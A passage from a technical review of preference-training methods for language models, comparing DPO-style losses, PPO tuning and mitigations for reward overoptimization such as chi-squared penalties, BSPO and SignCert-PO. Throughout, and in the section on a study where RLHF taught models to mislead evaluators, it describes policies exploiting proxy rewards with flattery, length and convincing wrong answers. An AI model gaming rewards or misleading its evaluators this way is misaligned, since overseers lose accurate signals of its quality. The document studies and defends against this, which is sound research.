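On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss, which compares the two answers, beat every pointwise loss, which scores them separately, on both chat benchmarks. Every pairwise loss also had a higher average math score than every pointwise loss at 14 billion parameters. The choice between DPO's log-ratio and ORPO's log-odds made no consistent difference.

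The actual division of the eight methods into two groups of four gave the largest gap of all 70 possible divisions on the Llama model, so p = 1/70, or 0.014. The repeat on Mistral is stronger evidence than this p-value because it tests the pattern on a different model. Averaging each method's three best settings also gave the same split on the Llama model, so the results don't depend on one lucky run.

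Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to how each kind of loss treats the overall level of a prompt's scores. Suppose a policy's implicit scores are 3 for the preferred answer and 2 for the rejected one. A pairwise logistic loss depends only on the difference of 1, so it equals 0.31. ASFT's pointwise loss adds −log σ(3) and −log σ(−2), which gives 2.18, mostly because the rejected answer's score is too high. Lowering both scores by 2.5 cuts the pointwise loss to 0.95 but leaves the ranking and the pairwise loss unchanged. Training with the pointwise loss therefore uses some of the model's capacity to shift both scores for a prompt up or down together, leaving less for correcting pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

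If this explanation is right, the gap should be small when the task is easy enough to leave the model spare capacity, or so hard that the model can't learn the difficult pairs anyway. This fits the near-ties on summaries and on chat data with a 3-billion-parameter model. Toy experiments also support the explanation, but Gorbatovski and colleagues leave open whether removing the bias is useful in itself.

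The pointwise losses may also have needed a different range of learning rates. On the Llama 8B model, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest rate tried, so a lower one might have narrowed the gap. DPO did best at the highest rate tried, so a higher one might have improved it too.

### How much of each improvement remains after more tuning?

The sweep didn't cover every way to combine or extend pairwise losses. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao and colleagues sorted the changes in more than ten DPO variants into seven components and added them to DPO one at a time. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three passes over pairs that a reward model had labelled. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 as the judge, and the average change over four measures (two judges, each with and without the length correction).

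| Version of DPO | Length-controlled win rate | Average change over four measures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 41.9% | – |
| Further tuning only | 43.7% | +1.5 |
| Length normalization | 44.3% | +1.8 |
| Contextual scaling | 41.1% | +0.2 |
| Rejection sampling | 42.9% | +0.1 |
| Mixed reference policy | 40.2% | 0.0 |
| Margin | 41.7% | −0.7 |
| IPO's squared loss | 39.5% | −1.2 |

Length normalization was the best single change to DPO, but further tuning of plain DPO gained almost as much. Comparing only with the starting version would have overstated the benefit of length normalization. The other changes did little or made the results worse.

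The combined method, RainbowPO, reached 51.7 per cent, against 43.7 for the further-tuned DPO and 48.4 for a tuned SimPO. It uses length normalization, contextual scaling (a weight on each pair) and a reference that mixes the SFT model with SimPO's fixed margin. A little over 1 point of its gain came from adjusting the learning-rate warm-up, which isn't specific to the method.

Zhao and colleagues added one component at a time, searched for its best settings and chose at least some of them by their AlpacaEval scores. With a standard error of about 0.8 points, picking the highest-scoring of 20 equally good settings would add only about 1.5 points, so chance in the selection can't explain an 8-point lead. The lead fell to 4.0 points without the length correction, and to 3.8 and 1.5 points with a Llama model as the judge. The test covers one starting model and one benchmark, so the advantage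 may not carry over to other tasks.

The same study also ranked methods that had received less tuning. After a single pass, DPO's length-controlled win rate was 38.0 per cent, while ORPO's was 22.9, the same as the untrained starting model's. In the sweep by Gorbatovski and colleagues, ORPO was level with DPO. The starting models and data differed, but the separate supervised stage and tuned β probably account for much of the difference in results.

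*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2025) covered more tasks but tuned less. It tested DPO and its variants on 13 benchmarks, including dialogue, reasoning, math and truthfulness, in three setups: with supervised fine-tuning, without it, and without it but starting from an instruction-tuned model. Preference training improved math, helped little with complex reasoning and often came close to its best result with a small part of the data. According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, the study kept β fixed and used models of one size. Its results are therefore better evidence of when preference training helps than of which loss is best.

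### Variants aimed at overoptimization

Some variants try to fix the KL penalty itself. A chi-squared penalty charges for the probability ratio instead of its logarithm:

χ² = E_π[ π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ] − 1

The difference is large for rare answers. The third section's example of a policy that exploits heavy-tailed errors has a KL distance of 0.07 nats but a chi-squared distance of about 25,000. If the reward model's errors have standard deviation s on the SFT model's answers, a policy can't raise its average error by more than s√χ². If s is finite, a limit on χ² therefore prevents the failure that no KL coefficient can rule out.

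The optimal policy also responds less sharply to the reward than it does under a KL penalty. With a penalty of (β/2)χ², the ratio π/π_SFT equals (r − c)/β wherever that is positive and zero elsewhere, where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. The ratio therefore grows linearly with r rather than exponentially.

In a DPO-style loss, this means replacing the log-ratio with the ratio, which can stall training. If training lowers every token's log-probability by 0.027 nats in a 200-token answer, the ratio falls to 0.0045 and the gradient on that answer becomes about 220 times smaller than at the start. This is realistic, because Rafailov and colleagues found that preferred answers usually lose probability during DPO training. Keeping the log-ratio alongside the ratio avoids the stall, because the log-ratio's gradient doesn't shrink with the ratio.

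Neither broad comparison tested a chi-squared penalty. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried another replacement for DPO's penalty, the forward KL divergence, at six values of β. It scored 28.4 per cent on math at 14 billion parameters, against DPO's 32.8. But forward KL mainly penalizes a policy for dropping answers that the SFT model gives, while chi-squared penalizes it for raising the probability of answers that are rare under the SFT model, so this result isn't evidence against chi-squared.

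Importance sampling addresses the mismatch between the answers in the data and those the policy now writes. It weights each pair by how likely the current policy is to produce its answers, relative to the model that wrote them. The weights can become very uneven, because small differences per token multiply over a long answer. If the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the weighted data is only as informative as about 2 per cent of the original pairs, or about 1,100 of UltraFeedback's 61,000. Weights also can't help with the unrated third answer in the earlier example, because no pair contains it.

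The closest method tested is rejection sampling, which generates many answers from the SFT model and keeps the higher-scoring ones more often, so that the preference dataset is closer to what the ideal policy would write. Zhao and colleagues tried five settings of how strongly it favours high scores. The best gave 42.9 per cent, below the 43.7 that plain DPO reached with further tuning. Adding rejection sampling to length-normalized DPO lowered the score.

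A third approach varies β from pair to pair, on the assumption that some preferences deserve more trust than others. ε-DPO, from *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, does this during training. The paper's frontier plots sweep β only down to 0.01, which would leave DPO undertuned in setups like the larger chat models of Gorbatovski and colleagues, where DPO's best β was lower.

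Zhao and colleagues' contextual scaling also varies β, multiplying it by a larger factor when the SFT model is confident about the tokens in both answers. This keeps the policy closer to the SFT model on those pairs. On its own, contextual scaling changed DPO's scores by only 0.2 points on average. Removing it from RainbowPO lowered the length-controlled win rate by 3.1 points, so it may help only in combination with other changes.

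### What an average tie can hide

Two losses with the same average can suit different tasks. At 14 billion parameters, Cal-DPO had the highest score on grade-school math, 87.6 per cent against DPO's 87.3, but scored 3.8 points lower than DPO on a set of competition problems. SimPO had a higher average than ASFT but scored 4.5 points lower on university-level science questions. With eight losses and six problem sets, some of these differences will be due to chance, so a developer who picked a loss for one task would need to confirm the choice on new problems.

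The ranking of the losses may also depend on how much instruction data the supervised stage uses. In a summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Gorbatovski and colleagues say that 5 to 10 per cent of the data was enough for most of the benefit. With only 1 to 5 per cent, DPO and IPO did better than the other losses. At 3 per cent, ASFT, which finished last on Arena-Hard, overtook ORPO and SimPO.

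SimPO, ORPO and ASFT also save memory by not using the SFT model, but DPO doesn't have to keep that model loaded throughout training either. DPO trains on fixed pairs, so a developer can compute the SFT model's probabilities once, store one number per answer and unload the model.

SimPO saves more training time. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it scored 48.0 per cent after one training pass and 48.4 after three with extra tuning. DPO scored 38.0 after one pass and 43.7 after three with extra tuning, so on this benchmark SimPO did better after one pass than DPO did after three.

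## What does tuning the rest of PPO change?

A sweep of β leaves PPO's other settings unchanged, including how far each update may move the policy, the learning rate, the batch size, how many times training reuses each batch, and how rewards are rescaled. A baseline with a good β can still be weak if these are poorly chosen. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of PPO with a second penalty beat ordinary PPO by 7.5 points of win rate. The two versions also differed in learning rate and in how many times they reused each batch, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the second penalty. Two other studies ran a new method on settings chosen for PPO. One method still won 57 per cent of direct comparisons, and the other tied with PPO on reward.

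### How clipping limits an update on an exploited answer

PPO trains on answers written by the previous policy, the version of the model that existed when the batch began. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the policy in training divided by its probability under the previous policy. The advantage A measures how much better than expected the token turned out, judged by the reward model and by the network that estimates the expected score. PPO maximizes

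min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where the clip function moves any ρ outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε to the nearest end of that range. The number ε is the clip range, and 0.2 is a common value.

Suppose a reward model scores answers too highly when they end by flattering the user. The policy generates one that scores 5 when the value network predicted 2. For simplicity, we can assume that every token in the flattering sentence has an advantage of 3.

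| ρ | ρA | Clipped term | Objective (the smaller) | Does training still raise the token's probability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Yes |
| 1.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | Yes |
| 1.3 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 | No |

1. At the start of the update the two policies are identical, so ρ is 1, and the gradient raises the tokens' probabilities in proportion to the advantage.
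2. The gradient continues while ρ is below 1.2.
3. Above 1.2 the objective is fixed at 3.6. Raising ρ further gains nothing, so the gradient from that token is zero.
4. PPO then collects a new batch. The updated policy becomes the previous policy, ρ returns to 1 and the allowance starts again.

The stopping point doesn't depend on the size of the advantage, so the gradient stops at a ratio of 1.2 even for a token with an advantage of 50. If training has lowered a good token's probability by mistake, as in the first row, the gradient remains and PPO can undo the error.

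Clipping only loosely limits how far the policy moves. A token whose probability rises 20 per cent in every batch is ten times as likely after 13 batches. If the probability of each token in a 20-token sentence rises 20 per cent, the whole sentence becomes 38 times as likely within one batch. Clipping also removes only the incentive to push ρ further. A large step can still carry ρ well past 1.2, and updates for other tokens can move it too because they change the same weights. On the first step of every batch ρ is 1 everywhere, so a run that takes one step per batch is never clipped.

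Clipping slows real improvements as much as exploits, because the rule uses the proxy reward whether or not that reward is accurate. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced P3O, a relative of PPO that learns from the difference between the scores of two answers to each prompt, and tested it with and without clipping. With clipping, the policy earned more proxy reward at a given KL distance, particularly early in training, but ended with slightly less. The benefit was greater at higher learning rates, since a low learning rate keeps ρ close to 1 anyway, so a developer has to sweep the clip range and the learning rate together. In the ODIN sweeps, smaller clip ranges also helped when rewards were not clipped.

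P3O can apply the clip to whole answers. In the version that Wu and colleagues preferred, the gradient stops once the log-odds between the two answers have moved by ε. At ε = 0.2, this limits the change in the odds to a factor of 1.22, which is far stricter than letting each token's probability change by 20 per cent.

### Normalization and batch size

Many PPO implementations normalize the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* notes that TRL, a widely used open-source training library, does this in its PPO and describes it as important. The advantage already includes the KL penalty before normalization, so normalizing rescales reward and penalty together and doesn't change the balance that β sets.

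Normalization limits the influence of one extreme score, but it can also shrink the differences among the other answers. Suppose nine answers in a batch of ten have an advantage of 0 and one exploit has 10. After normalization, the exploit has 3 and the others have −0.33. If the exploit had 100, the normalized values would be the same, and 3 is the maximum for a batch of ten because no normalized value among n answers can exceed √(n − 1). But the standard deviation would then be 30, so a difference of 1 between two of the other answers would shrink to 0.03, and the policy would learn almost nothing from the batch except the exploit.

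A larger batch reduces the effect of a single exploit, which can contribute at most √(n − 1)/n to the averaged update in a batch of n answers. That is 0.3 for ten answers and 0.04 for 512. The larger batch no longer helps once the policy has learned the exploit and a fixed share of every batch contains it. This may be one reason larger batches gave longer answers and no better scores in the ODIN sweeps.

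The level of the rewards matters as well as their spread. As the fourth section noted, a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt. The constant doesn't change the best policy, but Wu and colleagues prove that it changes PPO's updates. PPO gives the reward at the last token and passes it back to earlier tokens, multiplying it by a factor λ at each step. With λ = 0.95 and a constant of 2, the advantage is almost 2 too high for the final tokens and about 0.15 too high for a token 50 places earlier. Until the network that estimates the expected score has learned the constant, PPO reinforces the endings of all answers to that prompt, including bad ones. Methods that subtract another answer's score, or the average of several, cancel the constant exactly.

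### A second penalty, on distance from the previous policy

Clipping is one way to keep a policy near its predecessor. Another is to charge for the KL distance from the previous policy, in addition to the usual charge for distance from the SFT model. He and colleagues put both charges into one objective:

A(x, y) − β [ α KL(π ‖ π_SFT) + (1 − α) KL(π ‖ π_prev) ]

The average advantage under the policy replaces the reward, β sets the total strength of the penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, divides it between the SFT model and the previous policy. They argue that standard PPO confines the policy to the overlap of two regions, one around each of these references, and that the overlap shrinks as training moves the previous policy away from the SFT model. A combined penalty lets the policy move further from one reference if it stays closer to the other.

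The two penalties together are equivalent to a single penalty on distance from a blend of the two references, π_SFT^α π_prev^(1 − α), rescaled to sum to 1. The blend moves with the policy. He and colleagues argue that it moves towards better answers, which is true as long as the reward model is right.

Repeating their solution shows where this process ends. Let u be the logarithm of an answer's probability relative to the SFT model. If each update reaches its optimum, then apart from a constant for the prompt

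new u = (1 − α) u + r/β

With r = 1, β = 1 and α = 0.25, u goes from 0 to 1, then 1.75, then 2.31, and approaches 4. An ordinary KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.25 has the same optimum. In general the limit is r/(αβ), so in this idealized model the double penalty leads to the same policy as an ordinary penalty with coefficient αβ, but more slowly. How the policy gets there may still matter, as the gains from reference resets in the third section suggest.

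At α = 0, u has no limit and grows by r/β at every update. He et al. observed this failure in a method built on the same objective. Without the SFT reference, the policy wrote needlessly long answers, and 8 per cent of them never reached an end marker. Penalizing only divergence from the previous policy controls how fast overoptimization happens but does not prevent it.

The direction of the second penalty also mattered. Older forms of PPO use the forward KL divergence, measured from the previous policy to the new one. He and colleagues tried this direction and got steadier training but a consistently lower final reward.

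### How well tuned was the PPO baseline?

The main test used Qwen2-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. A larger model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, scored each answer from 1 to 10, and these scores were the training reward. The same model then judged the results on 1,000 test prompts.

| | PPO | Dual penalty | Dual penalty with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over the SFT model | 80.9% | 88.4% | 90.4% |
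| Win rate over PPO | – | 58.5% | 60.4% |
| Values of β searched | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Values of α searched | none | 5 | 5 |
| Chosen β | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Chosen α | – | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Weight on distance from the SFT model (αβ) | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 1 | 1 |

With 1,000 prompts, the difference between two of these win rates has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 3 points. The 7.5-point gap between PPO and the dual penalty is well outside that margin, but the 2-point gain from adding clipping is within it.

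The table lists several other explanations for the gap. If He and colleagues tried every combination, the dual versions had 25 settings against PPO's 5, an advantage of about 0.8 standard deviations by the calculation in the second section. The dual versions also trained at three times the learning rate and made one pass over each batch instead of four. Repeated passes change the policy more based on the same scores, including the wrong ones. The published search ranges for PPO cover only β, so it's unclear whether PPO would have closed the gap with the higher learning rate and one pass.

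The dual versions also ended up with a weaker penalty for diverging from the SFT model than any in PPO's sweep, where the lowest β was 0.01. Their penalty was 40 per cent below that without clipping and 10 per cent below it with clipping. PPO's chosen β of 0.03 fell inside the range it tried, so a smaller β would probably not have helped PPO at its existing learning rate and four passes, though it might have with gentler updates. He and colleagues also plot reward against KL distance for a range of β, and both dual versions lie above PPO. This comparison accounts for the choice of β but not for the learning rate or number of passes, and the plotted reward is the proxy the policies were trained on.

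Other results from the same study suggest that the PPO baseline was weak. On the same dialogue task, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, PPO won 80.6 per cent of comparisons with the SFT model, GRPO won 86.9 per cent, and RLOO, a similar algorithm, won 88.0 per cent. Neither GRPO nor RLOO has a second penalty, and RLOO's lead over PPO is almost the same as the dual penalty's, though the judges differ. With a newer Qwen model, RLOO led PPO by 23 points. He and colleagues say that PPO was sensitive to its hyperparameters and uncompetitive in their preliminary experiments, and they left it out of later tests with a reward model trained on human preferences.

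They improved the TRL version of PPO in one way, by giving the whole reward at the end of the answer, following design decisions discussed by Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* Averaged over three tasks, this version won 78.8 per cent of comparisons, against 75.5 for DPO trained on a fixed set of pairs and 83.6 for DPO trained on pairs the policy generated during training. Both versions of DPO used β = 0.1, copied from an earlier study. With so little tuning of either PPO or DPO, their ranking could change with different settings.

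The study's main method, DAR, drops PPO's update altogether. The policy imitates its own answers, each with a weight of

(π_SFT/π_prev)^α · exp(A/β)

up to a cap of 20. DAR averaged 92.4 per cent over the three tasks, 7.3 points more than GRPO, the best of the other methods. Almost all of the lead came from summaries and helpfulness, and on harmlessness the two methods tied. GRPO's chosen β of 0.04 was the highest value in its search, so a wider search might have improved it, and DAR had 20 combinations to GRPO's 6.

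DAR's cap is a likely reason for its stability. At the study's β of 0.05, exp(A/β) reaches the cap of 20 when the normalized advantage is only 0.15. Above that advantage, a vastly overrated answer counts no more than one slightly better than average, unless its probability has risen enormously since the start of training. The cap works much like reward clipping, which developers can add to PPO without a second penalty.

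### Studies that gave the tuning to PPO

Wu and colleagues tuned PPO more than the methods they compared it with, the reverse of the usual practice. They tried five learning rates for PPO, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 8 × 10⁻⁶, and kept the one with the best trade-off between reward and KL distance. They then ran P3O and an online version of DPO at that learning rate without further tuning. They also doubled PPO's batch size so that every method learned from the same number of answers, since P3O and DPO generate two answers per prompt.

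On helpful and harmless dialogues, the resulting 6-billion-parameter policies compared as follows.

| | P3O | Online DPO | PPO | SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.61 | −1.20 |
| KL distance (nats) | 9.8 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Average length (tokens) | 80 | 89 | 109 | 113 |

GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's 57.0 per cent of the time and to the SFT model's 69.3 per cent of the time. P3O's answers were the shortest, so a judge's bias towards length would have worked against it. P3O also beat online DPO, which had the same proxy reward but had moved further from the SFT model. Online DPO won 49.5 per cent of its comparisons with P3O when the proxy was the judge, but only 45.4 per cent when GPT-4 was.

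Only PPO had a tuned learning rate, so tuning P3O's would probably have widened P3O's lead. But the search covered only the learning rate. PPO's policy stopped at a KL distance of 7.0 nats, well short of P3O's, and a smaller β might have taken it further. In P3O's sweep of β from 0.02 to 0.2, larger values reduced final reward more than they improved efficiency. P3O also had higher proxy reward at equal KL distance, which a change in β alone would be less likely to explain.

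*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* ran both PPO and its own algorithm, KLQ, on TRL's default settings, which other developers had already optimized for PPO. The two tied on reward (see the third section), and each took about five hours on four GPUs. A sweep of learning rates confirmed that the default was a good choice for both, and KLQ was, if anything, less sensitive to the learning rate. Matching a baseline on settings tuned for that baseline is a better result for a new method than matching it after tuning both, but the compute budget ruled out the large sweep that could have shown whether KLQ had more to gain from tuning.

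GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, preferred KLQ at every KL coefficient on both datasets, even though the rewards were level. The evidence is thin because each dataset contributed only 32 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 9 points. The repeated wins also aren't independent, because the same prompts were reused at each coefficient.

### A faulty set-up can create the problem

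A baseline can also fail because of mistakes in the training pipeline, and then almost any repair looks like a mitigation. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that preference training made models better at convincing human evaluators but not more often correct. In one task, the policy answered questions about long stories by choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. The reward rose during training while accuracy slipped.

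Other researchers reran part of this experiment and first reproduced the result. They then found that the code cut each story off after about 480 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 88.6 per cent of the shortened training stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Without that information, a policy can only guess and make the guess sound convincing. The reward model didn't receive the story at all, so it couldn't penalize a wrong guess or an invented quotation. Each trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

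The researchers replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, asked the policy to reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. With those changes, the conflict between reward and accuracy disappeared, but accuracy stayed near chance. When they also gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, accuracy rose above 70 per cent during training.

The original researchers replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real evaluators also work with incomplete information. They added that human judges in earlier experiments on debate hadn't seen the full story either. The critics answered that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the paper doesn't mention the missing stories. The rerun covered only one of the paper's settings and included no human judges, and because it also switched models, it's hard to credit any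 single fix. The critics accept the wider claim that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, and the rerun doesn't refute it.

A broken pipeline can end up as the baseline in a test of mitigations. If someone had added an ensemble or a stricter KL penalty to the original pipeline and accuracy had stopped falling, the method would have appeared to cure overoptimization, when it had only kept the policy close to a starting model that couldn't answer the questions either. No value of β could have raised accuracy to 70 per cent, because neither the policy nor the reward model had the information. Before measuring what a mitigation adds, researchers therefore need to check that the baseline can succeed at the task, for example by confirming that the prompts reach both models in full.

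## Which other mitigations have been tested against a swept KL penalty?

Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO) and SignCert-PO have both been tested against a swept KL penalty, and each beat it in some settings. BSPO steers the policy away from tokens that would be unusual in the reward model's training data. SignCert-PO shrinks or reverses the update on an answer if a slight change in the reward model would move that answer from above average to below it. SignCert-PO's largest lead falls from 39 points to about 6 when the baseline is stopped at its best checkpoint. BSPO led in its developers' tests, but when a second group reran it, it won with small models and lost with larger ones. In theory, a chi-squared penalty can beat a KL penalty with any coefficient, but neither study tested one.

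### How BSPO works

A KL penalty keeps the policy near the SFT model, but the reward model may be reliable on some answers far from the SFT model and unreliable on others close to it. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to identify directly where the reward model is reliable. Their reward model has two output layers on one shared network. One gives the score, and the other is trained to predict the next token of the answers in the preference data. A token counts as supported if the second layer gives it a probability above a threshold, which was 1 in 10,000 in the main experiments.

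BSPO then changes the training target of PPO's value network, which estimates the expected score of an unfinished answer:

target after a supported token = the ordinary PPO target

target after an unsupported token = V_min

V_min is a constant, set to −15, that is below any value the network could otherwise predict. Suppose the value network predicts a final score of 2 for an unfinished answer. An ordinary supported token leaves that estimate near 2, so its advantage is about 0. An unsupported token drops the estimate to −15, so its advantage is about −17, and PPO makes the token much less likely. Supported tokens keep their usual values, whereas a KL penalty applies to every departure from the SFT model.

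Dai and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version with exact values, the policy ends up using only supported tokens and then improves until it has the highest proxy reward of any such policy. The proof rules out errors on unsupported tokens, but the proxy can still be wrong about answers made of supported ones.

To check that the rule finds the unreliable answers, they collected everything the policy wrote during three PPO runs and paired each answer with the SFT model's answer to the same prompt. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 72 to 76 per cent of pairs when the policy's answer contained only supported tokens, and on 58 to 62 per cent when it didn't. The gap appeared in every run, but part of it may come from length. If each token had a 0.1 per cent chance of being unsupported, about 10 per cent of 100-token answers would contain one, compared with 39 per cent of 500-token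 answers. PPO also tends to exploit the proxy in long answers.

The rule also checks each token separately, so it can accept an answer that is extremely unlikely under the preference data. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 2 in 10,000, passes the test, although its total log-probability is about −850 nats. Repetition also passes easily, because a phrase becomes a likely continuation after it has appeared several times.

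### Did BSPO beat every KL coefficient?

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B against proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled the 30,000 preference pairs used to train the proxies. The paper compared BSPO to PPO without a penalty, PPO with a KL penalty, constrained PPO and two conservative ensembles of four reward models. With all three proxies, BSPO's gold reward kept rising and ended highest, while most of the baselines overoptimized.

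They also plotted gold reward against KL distance for BSPO and for PPO with several KL coefficients. The PPO runs improved steadily only near the SFT model, whereas BSPO kept improving at larger distances. This is the right kind of comparison because Gao and colleagues found that PPO runs with different coefficients fall on the same curve of gold reward against KL, so even a few coefficients can trace most of it.

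The plot doesn't rule out that some KL coefficient could match BSPO. The text doesn't state which coefficients were plotted, so it's hard to tell whether the best one was among them. BSPO's published algorithm also keeps an ordinary KL penalty, whose coefficient is missing from the list of settings, so the plot may compare a penalty alone with a penalty plus the support rule. The policy's learning rate was 10⁻⁵, higher than any of the five rates Wu and colleagues tried for PPO. If the baselines used the same rate, a lower one might have raised their curve, as the previous section suggested for other PPO baselines.

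Some of the other evidence for BSPO is stronger. Its results barely changed across four values of V_min from −10 to −25, and thresholds from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ all worked, though improvement was slower at 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷. Its lead therefore doesn't depend on one particular setting. BSPO also stayed ahead when 15 per cent of the labels were wrong, and on a second dataset.

Dai and colleagues used GPT-4o in place of human judges to compare policy checkpoints from steps 79 and 158. The policies were trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

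| Checkpoint | Win rate over the starting model | BSPO's win rate over it (step 158) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, step 79 | 50.8% | 60.5% |
| PPO, step 158 | 46.8% | 63.1% |
| Worst-case ensemble, step 79 | 53.2% | 56.4% |
| Worst-case ensemble, step 158 | 51.8% | 56.8% |
| BSPO, step 158 | 61.5% | – |

Stopping PPO at step 79 would have narrowed BSPO's lead only slightly. But this PPO had no KL penalty, and because there were only two checkpoints, it could have peaked earlier. BSPO also beat DPO on about 74 per cent of prompts, but the study lists no β for DPO, so the result is weak evidence about how BSPO compares with a tuned DPO. The study also didn't include a length penalty, although answers from plain PPO and one ensemble grew almost to the maximum length.

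### The case for a chi-squared penalty

The chi-squared penalty, (β/2)χ², which the seventh section introduced as a change to DPO, can also replace the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. The best policy then multiplies each answer's SFT probability by a factor that grows linearly with the reward r, whereas under the KL penalty the factor grows exponentially. The two factors are nearly the same when r/β is small, so sweeping β under either penalty gives nearly the same policies close to the SFT model. When r/β is larger, the KL penalty gives far more weight to the answers with the very highest rewards.

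In an invented example, the SFT model responds to one prompt with a poor answer with probability 0.5, a sound answer with probability 0.4999 and an exploit with probability 0.0001. The proxy rewards for these answers are 0, 1 and 3, and the gold rewards are 0, 1 and −1.

| β | Gold reward, KL penalty | Gold reward, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.42 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.63 | 1.00 |
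| 0.01 | −1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.001 | −1.00 | 0.60 |

No KL coefficient gives a score above 0.88, because any β small enough to remove the poor answer also makes the exploit common. The chi-squared penalty removes the poor answer while the exploit's probability is still below 0.1 per cent, though it does overoptimize once β is much smaller. So another penalty can beat every KL coefficient for some reward models, even without the unbounded, heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied.

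There is also a guarantee about true quality. As long as β is large enough that no answer's probability falls to zero, the multiplier simplifies to 1 + (r − r̄)/β, where r̄ is the SFT model's average score. If V is an answer's true quality, the policy's average quality then changes by exactly

Cov(V, r) / β

with the covariance taken over the SFT model's answers. Quality rises whenever the proxy and true quality are positively correlated on ordinary answers, which researchers can check before training starts. However, the guarantee covers only mild optimization. If the worst answer scores three standard deviations below average, β must be at least 3σ, and the average proxy reward can then rise by only a third of a standard deviation. Beyond that point, low-scoring answers disappear, the policy concentrates on the top scores and the formula no longer holds.

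The chi-squared penalty is also awkward to apply to long answers. If training makes every token of a 200-token answer 5 per cent more likely, the answer's KL term is about 10 nats but its probability ratio is about 17,000. A chi-squared penalty on whole answers would be enormous for this modest change, and a few sampled answers would dominate any estimate of the penalty.

Whether the penalty helps in practice depends on how often real reward models give very high scores to rare, low-quality answers. Kwa and colleagues found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. This weakens the case for the penalty but doesn't settle it, because the example above requires only one bounded exploit. A direct test would sweep β for both penalties on the same proxy and compare the highest gold reward each one reaches.

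### Constrained PPO chooses a KL coefficient indirectly

One of the baselines in the BSPO study, constrained PPO, came from Moskovitz and colleagues in 2023. It sets a target θ for the average proxy reward and looks for the policy closest to the SFT model that reaches it:

minimize KL(π ‖ π_SFT) subject to E_π[r] = θ

The standard way to solve this is to attach a multiplier μ to the constraint and maximize μE_π[r] − KL. Dividing by μ gives the ordinary penalized objective with β = 1/μ. With a single reward model, some KL coefficient would therefore also produce the ideal solution to the constrained problem. Constrained PPO can beat a complete sweep of β only by training more smoothly, though it might find a good β with fewer runs. With several reward models, each has its own multiplier, so the method can also balance them in ways that one β can't.

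To choose the target, Dai and colleagues ran PPO several times without a penalty, noted the proxy reward at which the gold reward started to fall in each run, and kept the most cautious value. This gave constrained PPO information about the gold reward that a developer wouldn't have, but it was still the least stable method they ran. The proxy reward stayed close to its target, while the gold reward kept changing and answer lengths varied unpredictably.

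They chose the variant that worked best in the original paper, but replaced its several rule-based rewards with one learned reward model and simplified how the algorithm limits μ. They attribute the result to the general instability of multiplier methods, and the unpredictable answer lengths support this explanation. The result also shows why a target on the proxy reward isn't enough on its own. Many policies have the same average proxy reward, but their gold rewards can differ widely, so the target doesn't determine the gold reward until training has found the policy closest to the SFT model.

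### SignCert-PO: discounting fragile rankings

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) builds on GRPO, which favours answers that score above the average of those sampled for the same prompt. If the proxy reward puts an answer on the wrong side of that average, training pushes it in the wrong direction. The paper's method, SignCert-PO, therefore estimates how easily each answer could move to the other side.

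A reward model's score is usually a weighted sum of features from its last layer, r = w·h + b. For answer j, let A_j be its score minus the group average, and let D_j be the distance between its features h_j and the group's average features. The smallest change to the weights w that flips the sign of A_j has size

Δ_j = |A_j| / D_j

and SignCert-PO multiplies the answer's advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j. In each batch, it sets ε so that a chosen fraction q of the answers have Δ_j below ε. Those answers get a negative multiplier, so training pushes them the opposite way. The invented example below shows three answers from a group of eight, with ε = 0.25.

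| Answer | A_j | D_j | Δ_j | Multiplier | Advantage used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly good | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Slightly above average | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.15 |
| High score, very unusual features | 1.4 | 7 | 0.2 | −0.25 | −0.35 |

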